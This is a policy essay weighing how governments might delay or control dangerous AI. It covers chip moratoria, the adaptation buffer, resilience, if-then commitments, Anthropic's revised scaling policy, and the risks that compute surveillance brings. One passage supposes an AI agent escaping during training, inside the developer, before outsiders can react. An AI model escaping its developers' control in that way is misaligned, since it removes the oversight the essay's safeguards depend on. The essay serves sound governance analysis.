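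Depending on when they act, authorities may need to restrict training, inference, or further training of finished models. Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on new training doesn't affect the copies already running. A government that waits until then also needs control over inference, which requires monitoring far more computers.

Barnett and colleagues list 35 interventions and rate how ready the technology for each one is. By their ratings, 15 face no technological hurdle, including data-centre inspections, tracking of chip shipments and protection for whistleblowers. Another 12 need significant work, and 8, including location checks built into hardware, have no working prototype. Most of the plans they examine rely on some of those eight.

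One plan would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. Rival states could verify the halt fairly easily, because chip factories are large, expensive and few. Delay weakens the plan. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years, and at that rate a moratorium that started two years late would leave ten times as much compute in place.

They suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on research, which seems optimistic. Suppose that, with today's methods, training a dangerous system would take 1,000 times as much compute as training today's largest model. If compute grew 5-fold a year and methods improved 3-fold, developers could train it in about two and a half years. If compute stopped growing but methods kept improving 3-fold a year, they would need a little over six years. The delay would be longer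 if a shortage of chips also slowed research, but it would reach decades only if research slowed a great deal.

Even six years would be valuable if governments used them well. According to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, the AI Futures Project has published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through global rules and more open data centres. If work on on-chip meters started now, they could be used in the later years of such a delay. Until the early 2030s, the states involved would have to rely on inspectors, chip records and switched-off sites.

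### Using the delay to strengthen defences

Helen Toner of CSET took a different view in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that keeping an AI ability from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls, because the cost of reaching it falls so quickly. She wanted governments to prepare society during what she called the "adaptation buffer", the time between a leading developer reaching an ability and that ability becoming widely available.

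Her argument holds only if the leading developers reveal new dangers first, the buffer is long enough, and a defence exists. The first condition is mostly true outside specialised biology. The second is doubtful, since open-weight models are only about four to eight months behind the leading ones. If AI also doubled the followers' pace, they could cover the same distance in two to four months. Governments could lengthen the buffer by requiring developers to report dangerous abilities in unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026.

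Whether a defence can be ready in time depends on the danger. A few months may be enough to repair software but not to prepare for a biological attack. Toner's approach is also aimed at misuse by outsiders, so it offers little protection against an AI agent that escapes during training, which would happen inside the leading developer before the buffer begins.

### Preferring resilience to restriction

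Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that dangerous AI will arrive as suddenly as forecasts with short timelines imply. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Inventing a method can be quick, but companies and public services take much longer to build products around it and change how they work. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limited access. They also think nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to justify drastic policies.

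They therefore prefer resilience, meaning measures that limit harm and speed recovery whatever form the danger takes. They argue that restricting AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because everyone depends on those companies' security and good behaviour.

Naam's figures support the claim that AI does much worse at messy real work than on tests. The disagreement is about whether slow adoption matters. A developer that uses AI to improve its own models doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to change, and METR's study suggests that doing so is already speeding up Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack also didn't depend on wide adoption. A defender of the essay could answer that better isolation, an ordinary safeguard, would have prevented the attack.

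Poor forecasts are also a weak reason not to prepare for an early date, since someone who can't predict when AI will become dangerous can't rule out 2028. They are a stronger reason to avoid measures that only make sense if the danger arrives when predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor can oppose a training ban without contradicting their support for incident reports, whistleblower protection and research on monitoring, measures that Barnett and colleagues would also want.

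### If-then commitments

People who disagree about when AI will gain a dangerous capability can still agree on what to do if it does. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper by Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, sets out commitments of this kind, under which the developer of a model with a dangerous capability must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Sceptics can accept such a commitment because the condition may never be met, and people who expect the capability next year get the commitment before it is needed.

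The promise is useful only if

W ≥ L

where W is the time between the trigger and the danger, and L is the lead time of the safeguard. With SL5 security already built, L is six months, so the trigger has to be an ability that appears at least six months before the dangerous one. If AI progress doubles in speed, W halves and the trigger must be set earlier. For on-chip meters, L is at least five and a half years. No test of a model gives that much warning, so a government has to start those on a fixed date.

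Anthropic has made the best-known commitments of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on regular risk reports and published plans for safety work.

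The revision shows that a single company's promise to pause is likely to depend on what its rivals do. A company that stops alone loses its position and may not make anyone safer if a rival continues, so its promise weakens as competitors get closer. The public can still learn from the revised policy, but a regulator has much less reason to expect a pause. A law that applied the same trigger to every large developer would remove this problem among domestic companies. It would not bind foreign competitors, so the trigger may eventually need a treaty.

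Vague triggers also cause trouble. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. A legislature should name the measurement, let someone outside the company make it, and say what happens when the result is uncertain. It could require the safeguards whenever the middle estimate passes the threshold, and allow the company to appeal while the safeguards are in place.

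### Whether political will is what is missing

A common objection is that governments already know enough but don't want to act. Barnett and colleagues partly support this by rating 15 of the 35 interventions as needing no new technology. If they are right, a lack of technology isn't what holds those 15 back. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. More research on chip meters would probably not have changed Trump's position.

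But political will can change much faster than a chip design can. Lifland and colleagues changed their minds within a week of one study, and a serious incident could change a government's mind as quickly. Barnett and colleagues warn that without work now, a halt will be difficult later "even if there is will to do so". If the government had a register of chips, a president who wanted to stop dangerous training after a disaster could send inspectors to particular data centres. Without one, the president might have to choose between doing very little and shutting down far more computing than necessary.

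States are also reluctant to accept limits they can't verify, so a lack of verification tools can weaken political will. Better tools would remove that reason for reluctance, but states would still want to get ahead of each other. Advocates should therefore push first for the measures that are ready and ask for research funding for the rest, which is a much smaller request than a treaty.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

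Compute controls let whoever runs them monitor and stop other people's work. Ansari collects warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip registers, that large AI companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors, and that regulators could suppress academic and open-source research. Countries with few chips would have little say in rules that affect them. Barnett and colleagues include tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers in their list, and rate it as technologically ready. This makes it more worrying, because no engineering obstacle would stop a government from using it against critics.

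Controls also become more intrusive over time, because better methods let ever smaller sites reach the same AI capability. Inspections would spread from a few giant companies to universities and ordinary businesses. Controls meant to last two or three years can therefore be much narrower than controls meant to last twenty, and supporters should say how long they want the controls to last.

Leaving AI development unrestricted can also concentrate power. A company that automated its research well before anyone else could gain an advantage that customers, courts and competitors could not easily check. Barnett and colleagues count this among the dangers a halt would address, and they argue that regulating a dangerous system after its release would require far more invasive measures than overseeing chips beforehand. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on the halt applying equally to everyone,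 because a halt that left one company or government free to continue in secret would concentrate power further.

Several limits would reduce the risk of abuse without defeating the purpose. A law can restrict monitoring to the largest sites, forbid officials to use the records for any other purpose, and require a court's approval before anyone searches a researcher's files. Emergency powers can expire after 90 days unless the legislature renews them. The rules should also bind military and intelligence agencies, which are most able to run a large project without outside scrutiny.
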